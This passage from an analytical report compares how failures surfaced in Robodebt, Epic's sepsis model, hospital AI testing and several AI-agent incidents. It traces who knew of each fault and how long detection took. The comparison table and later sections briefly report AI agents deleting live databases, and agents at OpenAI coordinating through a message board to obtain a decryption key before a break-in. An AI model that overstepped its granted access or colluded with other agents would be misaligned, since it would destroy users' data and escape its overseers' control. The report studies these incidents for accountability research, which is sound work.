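| December 2016 | A letter from the tax office about the use of its data | The program paused in January 2017 and later resumed |
| 2016–2019 | Numerous tribunal decisions against averaging | The program continued |
| 2018 | Concerns that the head of Human Services raised with the department's chief lawyer | The program continued |
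| September 2019 | Advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, that aspects of averaging were unlawful | In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone |

The compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, worked on individual cases and could see evidence that contradicted the averages. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her complaint that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She explained the fault clearly, but a help desk tells staff how to apply a procedure and normally has no authority to stop one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended real consultation with front-line staff on new programs and a process for managers to respond to staff feedback. It also recommended that senior officials spend some time serving the public.

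Some of the people who prepared the proposal had access to the legal advice, but ministers did not receive it with the proposal. The commission therefore recommended that proposals include any advice on whether they need a change in the law. It also wanted the departments to finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, because officials can more easily ignore a draft.

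Many tribunal members who heard appeals from welfare recipients rejected averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. Each decision settled only one person's case, so a department could accept the loss, cancel the debt and keep using the same method on everyone else. The commission recommended creating a system to bring important decisions to senior officials' attention, and publishing first-instance decisions so that other people could use them.

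Unlike at NASA, officials deliberately hid some of the information about Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It judged that both officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated. Better reporting channels would not have been enough if officials were willing to report false information.

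The Ombudsman's investigation should have been the best opportunity to stop the program early. It began in January 2017, after heavy public criticism, and the Ombudsman could question officials and ask for documents. In April, he concluded that the program was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed. The Royal Commission found that officials had given him the 2014 legal advice but falsely told him it concerned a different version of the program. The investigation may have done more harm than no investigation would have, because the government could now cite an independent finding in the program's favor.

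The Royal Commission said that one minister, Christian Porter, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had. It accused another, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, according to the Goulburn Post.

Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General gave his advice in September, and Justice Davies issued orders in November with both sides' consent. The lawsuit was the immediate threat to the program but not the only pressure on it. In The Conversation, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford credits community activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid together.

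### Who already knew, and who could force an answer

| Case | Origin | Who inside already knew | How the outsider got an answer | Time until the organization admitted the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | A management estimate of how many staff the bank needed | Call center staff and probably some managers | A union took the bank to a tribunal | Less than a month after announcing the cuts |
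| Deloitte | Citations that an AI completed and reviewers did not check properly | Nobody, on the public evidence, though the team knew it had used AI | A researcher went to the press | Seven weeks after delivering the report |
| Robodebt | A decision to treat average income as actual income | Lawyers, front-line staff and some senior officials | A welfare recipient sued the government | More than four years after the program began |

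Better detection would have helped Deloitte most, because one person looking up each source would have found the invented book before publication. The bank and the government already employed people who had seen the mistake, so another check would only have produced another ignored warning. Both needed a rule requiring a decision maker to respond to the warnings they already had.

The outsiders also differed in how easily they could prove their case. Rudge needed only a public report and his own knowledge of the field. The union had its members' testimony, but the bank held the call data. Robodebt's victims had the hardest task because each saw only their own debt, and the department expected them to disprove it with old payslips. A typical debt was also too small to justify hiring a lawyer, which is why legal aid mattered so much.

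The difference in delay may also reflect how much each organization stood to lose by admitting its mistake. The bank had to keep 45 employees and Deloitte had to return less than A$100,000, although both risked their reputations. The government had launched Robodebt to save billions of dollars. Three cases are too few to separate this explanation from the difficulty of proving the error, and the two probably reinforced each other.

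The technology explains some of the delay at Deloitte, because an invented citation looks just like a real one, but it explains very little of the delay in Robodebt. Automation let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, but understanding the mistake required only division by 26, and a compliance officer explained it in writing within about a year of the program's launch.

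Robodebt also shows a weakness of detection delay as a measure of how well an organization handles failure. Lawyers identified the legal problem before the department sent its first demand, so by that measure Robodebt did better than either of the other cases. The five years between the first legal advice and the end of the program are a better measure. To explain such a gap, investigators need to know when each warning reached someone who could stop the program and what that person did in response.

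## Hospitals that buy prediction models

A compliance officer could tell from a person's file that a Robodebt demand was wrong. A hospital's prediction model can be wrong about thousands of patients without the problem showing in any single file, so finding it requires comparing the model's predictions with what happened to a large number of patients. Hospitals differ greatly in whether anyone does this.

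### What a sepsis model does

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment improves survival, but the early symptoms are vague. A sepsis prediction model uses vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and other data from a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score, often several times an hour. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

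A lower threshold catches more septic patients but raises more false alarms. Sensitivity is the medical term for the share of septic patients that a model flags, the same measure as recall in the Vista study. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

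### Why a slow decline gives nobody an event to notice

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) describes sepsis models that were trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 at a Boston hospital and tested on later patients. One model used the same kinds of data as a commercial model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic records. Its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.578 by 2014–2016 and to 0.525 by 2017–2019.

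The main cause of the drop in AUC was the hospital's switch to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015. The model had been trained only on the old ones. When the researchers retrained it without any diagnosis codes, its AUC fell much less, from 0.716 to 0.671. Nothing broke on the day of the switch, and the model could still produce a score for every patient.

Developers commonly mix records from all years and test a model on a random part of them, which would have hidden the decline. When Yang and colleagues did this, the AUC was 0.787. They had to imitate Epic's product, so their figures do not describe the product itself, and they did not allow for a hospital retraining its model. The AUC of a simpler model using the same data fell less, from 0.706 to 0.626.

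Ward staff can find it very hard to notice that a model's performance has declined. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect of using a model from 2008–2010 in 2017–2019 on 100 consecutive intensive-care patients. The model misses one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raises seven more false alarms among the other 89. Every sepsis model misses some cases, so a doctor may not recognize one more missed case among many patients as a sign of decline.

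Patients and medical practice also change over time, and acting on a model's predictions can distort the data used to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation of kidney injury and death in intensive care, in which using predictive models could reduce their own accuracy and that of other models.

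### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That June, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. Their sample included 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

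Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, and at the hospital's threshold the model missed about 1,710 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, or about 6,900, and roughly 6,100 of these were false alarms. Doctors recognized many of the missed cases themselves, so these patients did not necessarily go untreated.

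Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The tuning objection is reasonable, but the threshold objection is weak, because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

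Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic as also arguing that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported this benefit as 7%, which matches 183 out of 2,552. Whether 183 earlier warnings justify some 6,100 false alarms depends on how much of a burden each false alarm is, which neither side measured.

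Much of the gap in AUC arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a definition of little clinical value. Like the payments team in Iyer's example, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures could misunderstand what Epic had measured.

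A hospital can make the same mistake in a local test, as a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients shows. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the original model ranked septic patients above others 87% of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A hospital that tested the model over whole stays would have missed that it gave almost no early warning.

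Epic's model performed poorly at Michigan in the first period anyone published, and these studies don't show that it got worse over time. The poor performance was as hard to notice as a slow decline because no single case exposed it. About three years passed between the release and the first independent result. Clinicians elsewhere had evidently seen part of the problem, since STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* recalls that doctors tuned out the alerts or hospitals turned them off. Ignoring an alert is a workaround that lets the doctor carry on while the threshold stays wrong. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* also notes that no central reporting is required when faulty AI deprives a patient of appropriate care.

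### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a newer definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis.

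The new version still raises many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The 60% figure excludes patients who became septic within an hour of arrival, before a basic blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. They made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan, so the model flagged about 42% of all septic patients there. Many of the excluded patients were probably already very ill when they arrived, so no prediction could have given much warning.

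All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study does not show how it performs without tuning. The researchers also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had the new one. Some of the remaining users may have tested the old model and found that it worked for their patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the old model's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital cannot tell from another hospital's results where in that range the model would fall for its own patients.

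### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis model and assigned people to run it. An earlier warning system there had worn staff out with alarms without improving patients' outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how the new system, Sepsis Watch, works in the emergency department:

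1. The model updates every patient's risk each hour.
2. A nurse from the rapid response team, which handles patients who suddenly get worse, reviews those at high risk on a tablet.
3. The nurse phones the emergency physician to discuss each of them.
4. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks whether staff complete each step on time.

Before the launch in November 2018, Duke ran the model silently on live data for three months. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold, which they had set so that one nurse would get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. A committee of nurses, physicians and administrators received weekly reports and approved changes. For example, after staff feedback, the rapid response nurses began calling the patient's own nurse with reminders instead of passing them through a charge nurse.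 As in the heart surgery studies, much of the preparation went into getting people who had rarely worked together to do so.

Duke's technical staff also built a page that showed daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and output scores. If a hospital changed its diagnosis codes, a page like this could show some inputs dropping to zero, even though no patient's case looked unusual.

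Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians within six months of the launch for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the physicians were more critical. One physician knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Another had noticed that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call about an hour later. This resembles the weakness that the Michigan researchers later found in Epic's model by analyzing 77,000 patients. Physicians can notice such a pattern more easily from phone calls than from scores in a record, and they can report it to the caller.

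Sendak and colleagues report how the sepsis system ran but not whether it helped patients. It was available 99.34% of the time, and on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven more were at high risk. Their table of treatment times and deaths covers only the six months before the launch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* cites some of those pre-launch figures as improvements.

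The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says without giving figures that Duke has since doubled the share of patients who receive a set of recommended steps within three hours. In the table from before the launch, 51% of septic emergency patients already received three such steps on time. That share could not double, so the claim must refer to a different measure or group of patients.

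None of the eight measures in the committee's weekly report counted the septic patients the model had failed to flag in advance. The committee could see whether nurses were getting too many alerts and whether treatment was on time, but it too might have missed a slow loss of sensitivity.

Another hospital system provides better evidence that such an arrangement can help patients. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report lower mortality after the system introduced a sepsis model that sent alerts to nurses. The nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to physicians, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics on time. The researchers could not separate the model's effect from the effect of staff paying more attention to sepsis.

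Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or about four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped. The nurses' work continued after the launch. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that the nurses did most of the work of fitting the tool into the hospital, such as managing the difference in rank between themselves and physicians, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that copied the software without the nurses would lose much of what made problems visible.

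### Which hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, for tasks ranging from predicting sepsis to scheduling. Their data came from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of the 1,696 surveyed hospitals that used such models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. According to Healthcare Dive, 44% had tested for bias, meaning that a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had developed their own models.

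*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares the same survey with the next one. The table shows what share of the hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them.

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
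| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Small | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Testing became more common overall, but the gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. The gap between small and large hospitals was much smaller, at nine points in 2024. A small hospital can apparently do about as well as a large one if it can share a system's analysts.

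The question's wording may exaggerate this advantage. It covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if its system had tested the model on patients elsewhere in the system. Such a test may not be enough. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of why the original model's performance varied across nine hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 patient encounters.

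In 2024, 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored any of its models after launch, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. Another 79% said their hospital monitored at least a few, which leaves about 3% who said it monitored none. Nearly three-quarters named more than one group as accountable for evaluating models. Several groups can catch more errors than one, but each may also assume that another is checking.

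About half of the hospitals invited to take the survey in 2024 responded, and they reported on their own practices. The survey did not cover how thorough the tests were or what they found, so it cannot show that testing made failures surface sooner. Profitable hospitals may also test more because they are better managed in general. Nong and colleagues suggest more direct reasons for skipping tests, including cost, a lack of technical skill and no financial incentive, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

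Hospitals have also added generative AI, which writes text such as replies to patients or summaries of their records. In the 2024 survey, 31.5% already had it in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The survey's questions about local testing covered only predictive models. Generative tools are harder to test because someone has to read a summary against the full record to find what it left out, whereas a hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient.

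### Who should do the testing

An independent rural hospital cannot devote 8,000 hours to a sepsis tool, and having hundreds of hospitals repeat the same analysis makes little sense. One alternative is to make vendors responsible. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to support their own data scientists but warned that more complex models might be impossible to validate locally. In that case, developers would have to publish more about their models' performance or share their code and data. Epic has improved in this respect, since its own figures for the new version (0.83 to 0.86) agree fairly well with the independent ones.

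Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect a decline in a model's performance by themselves. Suppose one treats 2,000 patients a year and 3.3% develop sepsis, the rate in the four-system study. If the model flags 40 of those 66 sepsis cases, its measured sensitivity is about 60%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 48% and 72%. The hospital could not tell a model that still worked from one whose sensitivity had fallen to 50%.

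A vendor's test is not enough on its own. With the same product, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of septic patients, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. A vendor also may not know that a hospital has changed its diagnosis codes or started drawing blood later, and it has a commercial reason to choose a flattering definition of success.

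A shared laboratory could save hospitals much of the cost without losing the local detail. Wong, Currey and colleagues applied the same method at each of the four health systems and combined the results without moving patient data between them. The laboratory could supply that method and the analysts to independent hospitals, and pool their results to detect a decline that no hospital could detect alone. Each hospital would still need to pay someone to report local changes, receive the results and get the threshold changed or the model switched off.

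## The cases compared: team, process or governance

The table compares 13 cases by their origins, surfacing point and detection delay, terms that apply even to failures as technically different as a sepsis model missing patients and an agent deleting a database. It places each origin at the level of the people who had the authority to act differently. It includes a governance origin only where there is evidence of a specific choice about goals, risk limits, resources or accountability. The last column lists people who knew of the fault, or of the weakness behind it, before the organization acted.

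| Case | Origins by level | Surfacing point | Detection delay | Who knew before the organization acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Team: a powerful token in a project file. Process: the host's API deleted data without confirmation | The founder | 10 minutes at most | An employee of the host |
| Replit | Process: the development and live versions shared a database | The user | Short, exact time not published | Nobody known |
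| Amazon, Kiro outage | Process: an overly broad role and no second approval | Probably Amazon's staff or monitoring | Under 13 hours | Nobody known |
| Amazon, wiki advice | Team: an engineer followed wrong advice. Process: an outdated wiki page | Not published | Not published | Nobody known |
| Meta, forum advice | Team: an employee followed wrong advice. Process: an agent could post without approval | Inside Meta, by whom not published | Under two hours | Nobody known |
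| OpenAI | Process: warnings did not reach incident leaders. Governance: executives reportedly put speed ahead of monitoring | Hugging Face | Five days at most (nine at OpenAI) | An internal team, on-call staff and two employees who emailed executives |
| Anthropic | Process: nobody checked that the test environment was offline | Anthropic's own review | From about three months to at least six | Nobody known |
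| UK AI Security Institute | Process: no live monitoring. Governance: a risk decision made for weaker models | Probably an outsider who challenged the code | Three days at most | Nobody known |
| Commonwealth Bank | Governance: management misjudged how many staff it needed | Call center staff | Under a month | Probably some managers |
| Deloitte | Team: staff let an AI complete citations. Process: an inadequate or skipped review | An outside academic | Seven weeks at most | Nobody known |
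| Sullivan & Cromwell | Team: lawyers broke the firm's AI policy. Process: the citation review missed the errors | Opposing lawyers | About a week | Nobody known |
| Robodebt | Process: the proposal reached ministers without the legal advice. Governance: a decision to treat average income as actual income | Lawyers advising the government | None, since they warned before the launch | Front-line staff, tribunal members and some senior officials |
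| Epic's sepsis model | Process: hospitals relied on the vendor's accuracy figures | Researchers at one customer | About three years | Doctors elsewhere who ignored the alerts |

The entries vary in reliability. Only Robodebt had a public inquiry that could compel evidence. The AI Incident Database lists a single press report for the forum incident at Meta. Wang and colleagues checked 253 records of agent incidents against more detailed sources and had to correct 76, usually for a number, a date or a model name. Two other records conflicted with their sources. One came from a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

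### Which level could have stopped most failures

Twelve of the 13 cases have an origin at the process level. The exception is Commonwealth Bank, where management made a wrong estimate and no routine clearly failed. Five cases have an origin at the team level and four at the governance level.

Counts like these can depend heavily on the counting rule. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) sorted 62 failures of AI agents into four layers: the controls on a single agent, interactions between agents, human supervision, and operations such as deployment and logging. Their main rule assigns each failure to the first layer that could have stopped it by working properly. A tighter limit on the agent could have stopped most of them, so 52 of the 62 (84%) went to the first layer and only one (2%) to operations. When they counted every layer involved in the same 62 failures, the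 shares were 85% for single-agent controls, 27% for interactions between agents, 69% for human supervision and 79% for operations.

The 13 cases can also be counted in different ways:

| Counting rule | Team | Process | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest level with an origin | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the highest level with an origin | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Every level with an origin | 5 | 12 | 4 |

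The process level leads under all three rules, so its lead does not depend on which rule is used. It may instead reflect how people describe failures. Companies announce new routines after a failure, as Amazon did with peer review, more readily than they criticize their executives. Investigators can also think of a missing check for almost any failure, because most harmful actions pass through some routine first.

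To know whether a check would have stopped a failure, someone has to compare what happens with and without it. Wang and colleagues express the effect of a suspected cause as a difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the suspected cause, and "do" means that the experimenter introduces or removes the cause. In their Replit scenario, H is the tests' use of the live database, and τ is about 0.5.

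One experiment recreated the first step of the OpenAI incident, in which agents began to cooperate. Half of its 70 agents could not finish their task because a decryption key had gone to another agent. Eleven agents posted requests for the key when a configuration file listed a shared message board, but none of 70 posted when the same line listed a read-only copy of a software store. The experiment used a different company's model and did not cover the break-in, but it supports the view that a decision about the test environment mattered. The other process origins in the table rest mainly on argument or on what organizations admitted afterwards.

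### Whether governance set the conditions

A routine can be missing because nobody funded it. The best evidence for this is the hospital survey, in which independent hospitals tested their predictive models much less often than members of larger systems did. A missing test at an independent hospital may therefore reflect its budget more than carelessness among its staff.

In three of the four cases with a governance origin (OpenAI, Commonwealth Bank and Robodebt), people inside the organization already knew of the fault or the weakness behind it. Someone already knew in only two of the other nine cases, and those people worked for a supplier or at other hospitals. This suggests that governance matters most after someone has given a warning. However, the pattern comes partly from how the table classifies cases, because an ignored warning is often the only evidence that executives made a choice.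 Without a public record of a warning, a governance origin is much harder to identify.

In the Kiro outage, Amazon's target for AI use may have encouraged engineers to give the agent too much access, but there is no evidence that it did, so the table leaves it out. The count of four out of 13 is therefore probably too low.

The cases suggest that someone could most often have stopped a failure at the process level. Governance clearly set the conditions for failure in only a few cases, though it may have done so in others.

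### Why so few public incidents show internal detection

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined who detects failures in a much larger sample. It started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes. Of the remaining 480 incidents, organizations detected 24 (5%) through internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings identified the other 456 (95%).

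Companies may catch more than 5% of their failures, because the database includes only failures that become public, and a company can often repair one it finds itself without telling anyone. Suppose companies catch 800 of 1,000 failures and outsiders catch the other 200. If 1% of the first group and 76% of the second become public, the database gains 8 records of internal detection and 152 of external detection. Internal detection then accounts for 5% of the records, although companies caught 80% of the failures.

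If a failure caught by outsiders is r times as likely to become public as one caught internally, a recorded internal share of 5% implies a true internal share of r / (r + 19). That is 5% if r is 1, 50% if r is 19, and 80% if r is 76. Nobody has measured r, so the true share could be almost anything from 5% upward. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents failures that companies resolve privately, but they still describe current practice as largely reactive based on the 95% figure.

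It is also easy to confuse the person who detected a failure with the person who publicized it. The public learned of the Kiro outage from the *Financial Times*, but Amazon had repaired it two months earlier. Someone classifying the incident from press reports could easily credit the journalists with detecting it. In eight of the table's 13 cases, people inside the organization using the tool were probably the first to recognize the failure. Two of these cases became widely known by other routes, Commonwealth Bank through a union and Robodebt through a series of legal challenges. The 13 cases are also not a random sample, because companies chose to disclose several of them.

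A company's own incident records avoid the publicity problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, while automated monitors detected the rest. At least 61.7% surfaced inside the provider, far above the 5% figure. Most of these incidents were faults in running a cloud service, which software can detect more easily than an unfair decision or an invented citation.

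For the provider's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents. The AI services' immaturity may explain part of the gap, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. The type of failure also contributes, because monitors adapted from other services did not always recognize invalid model output, so users often had to report it. This supports the view that technology affects where a failure surfaces, although the provider could also have built better monitors.

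### The link between monitoring and compliance

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with it, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it.

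The comparison is partly circular, because the test for compliance with Article 72 used the detection method along with words about monitoring in the reports. If a company's monitoring found the problem, that already counted as evidence of compliance. The detection method did not fully determine the result, since three of the 24 internally detected incidents still failed the test and about 24 of the other 456 passed it. But the overlap makes the 17-fold difference almost useless as a measure of what monitoring achieves. The very low p-value does not help, because it only rules out chance.

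A second comparison is somewhat better because its rating also covers whether the organization responded, disclosed the problem or withdrew the system. Of the internally detected incidents, 95.8% showed high or moderate alignment with a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, compared with 58.1% of the others. But the rating still includes monitoring. A cleaner test would leave that out and compare only what organizations did after an incident was detected.

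Mumtaz and colleagues raise a problem that even that test would have. Organizations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and the internally detected group has only 24 incidents. A company that publicizes its own discovery also has a reason to describe its monitoring in detail, so an automated keyword search has more to find.

Mumtaz and colleagues say they looked for public evidence and did not make legal judgments, so their figure of 77.1% non-compliance measures how rarely incident reports mention monitoring, not how often companies broke the law. Their sample also starts in 2020, but the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and Article 72 binds providers, while many failures begin with a deployer.

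### Objections to sorting failures by level

One objection is that the level assigned to a failure depends on where the investigator stops asking why, as in the Cali crash. Aviation has tried to reduce this problem with HFACS, a classification system with four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. An investigator who works through all four is less likely to stop at the pilot.

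In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this approach to AI. They look for causes in the system's design, the context of its use, and the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. They admit that the categories overlap. A badly specified reward, for example, can count as a fault in the system or in how someone defined the task. They advise using whichever category best helps to find a remedy. That works well for repairs but makes counts by category unreliable, because two companies could put the same fault in different categories. The three categories also describe the agent more fully than the organization, and none is specifically for an executive's deadline or an ignored warning.

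Even a fixed rule leaves room for disagreement. When a report named several causes, Wang and colleagues used the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counted as a "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. They had language models apply the labels, and a model that relabeled 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels chose the same root cause in 55. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) defend keeping several classification systems because different systems answer different questions. This is a good reason to list several origins for each failure and to distrust any chart that gives only one.

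Hindsight is another problem, because a warning looks clearer once people know what followed. OpenAI traces its agents' message board to May 12, when one agent left a note in a shared service asking for a file. After the breach, investigators could identify the note as the start of something dangerous, but in May it was just one odd file. By contrast, Robodebt's compliance officer described the fault itself in a complaint while the program was running.

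To judge a warning fairly, an investigator needs to know how many similar warnings were not followed by a breach. Suppose a team receives 400 alerts a year about agents behaving oddly, and one of them precedes a breach. The chance that any given alert precedes a breach is then 0.25%. If the team instead receives 20 alerts and five precede breaches, the chance is 25%. A brief pause might be worthwhile in both cases, but only in the second would ignoring an alert mean ignoring a clear warning.

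"Nobody known" in the table's last column may mean only that nobody searched. The Robodebt inquiry had access to internal documents and found warnings in several parts of the government. A similar search at Deloitte or Meta might find some too. Organizations that investigate themselves thoroughly can therefore look worse than those that do not.

The hardest objection to answer is that any failure can be called a governance failure, because executives could always have hired another reviewer, bought a better tool or waited another month. If the retailer's clerk misses a wrong refund, someone can argue that the board should have paid for another clerk, however many it already had. An explanation that fits every possible failure cannot be tested. But looking only at the team is no better, because every failure then counts as user error.

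### Evidence that could settle the level

Different records help explain failures at different levels. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the agent's tools. These can show whether an agent misunderstood its task or had more access than it needed. Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organization, such as who approved what, how warnings moved upward, which risks managers had accepted and how safeguards changed after launch. These can show whether a governance choice or a gap in procedure contributed to the failure.

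*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends that insurers push for this kind of investigation. Its standard is aviation, where investigators almost always examine maintenance schedules, training and communication as well as the technical fault. Insurers are unusually well placed to push for this because they can make such records a condition of paying a claim.

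Getting complete records can be difficult even in a cooperative investigation. METR (2026) planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice, the second time because its draft report had noted that the set of transcripts was incomplete. Complete records are even harder to get when a failure occurs between organizations, because each one holds only part of the record. Iyer notes that existing classifications mostly describe single systems and cover these failures least.

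Clearly defined dates in incident reports would also let researchers calculate detection delays for many incidents instead of reconstructing them from news stories. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft reporting form includes questions about when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but does not formally define these events. "End" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

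These considerations lead to a rule for assigning levels:

1. Name a specific act or omission, and an alternative that was available at the time.
2. Keep it only if the alternative would probably have prevented the harm. The best evidence is an experiment, followed by a similar organization that chose the alternative, and then a documented explanation of how the harm occurred.
3. Assign it to the lowest level at which someone had the authority to choose the alternative.
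4. Count a missing policy as a governance origin only if someone had asked for it or an earlier failure had shown the need.
5. List every origin that passes, and record the model's behavior separately.

The third step prevents an endless search for causes higher in the organization. If an engineer could have narrowed a role without asking anyone, the broad role is not a governance failure just because an executive could also have ordered the change. If the engineer asked and a manager refused, the refusal is a separate act at a higher level. The fifth step is needed because replays by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute showed that a model's behavior can contribute to a failure regardless of what the organization did.

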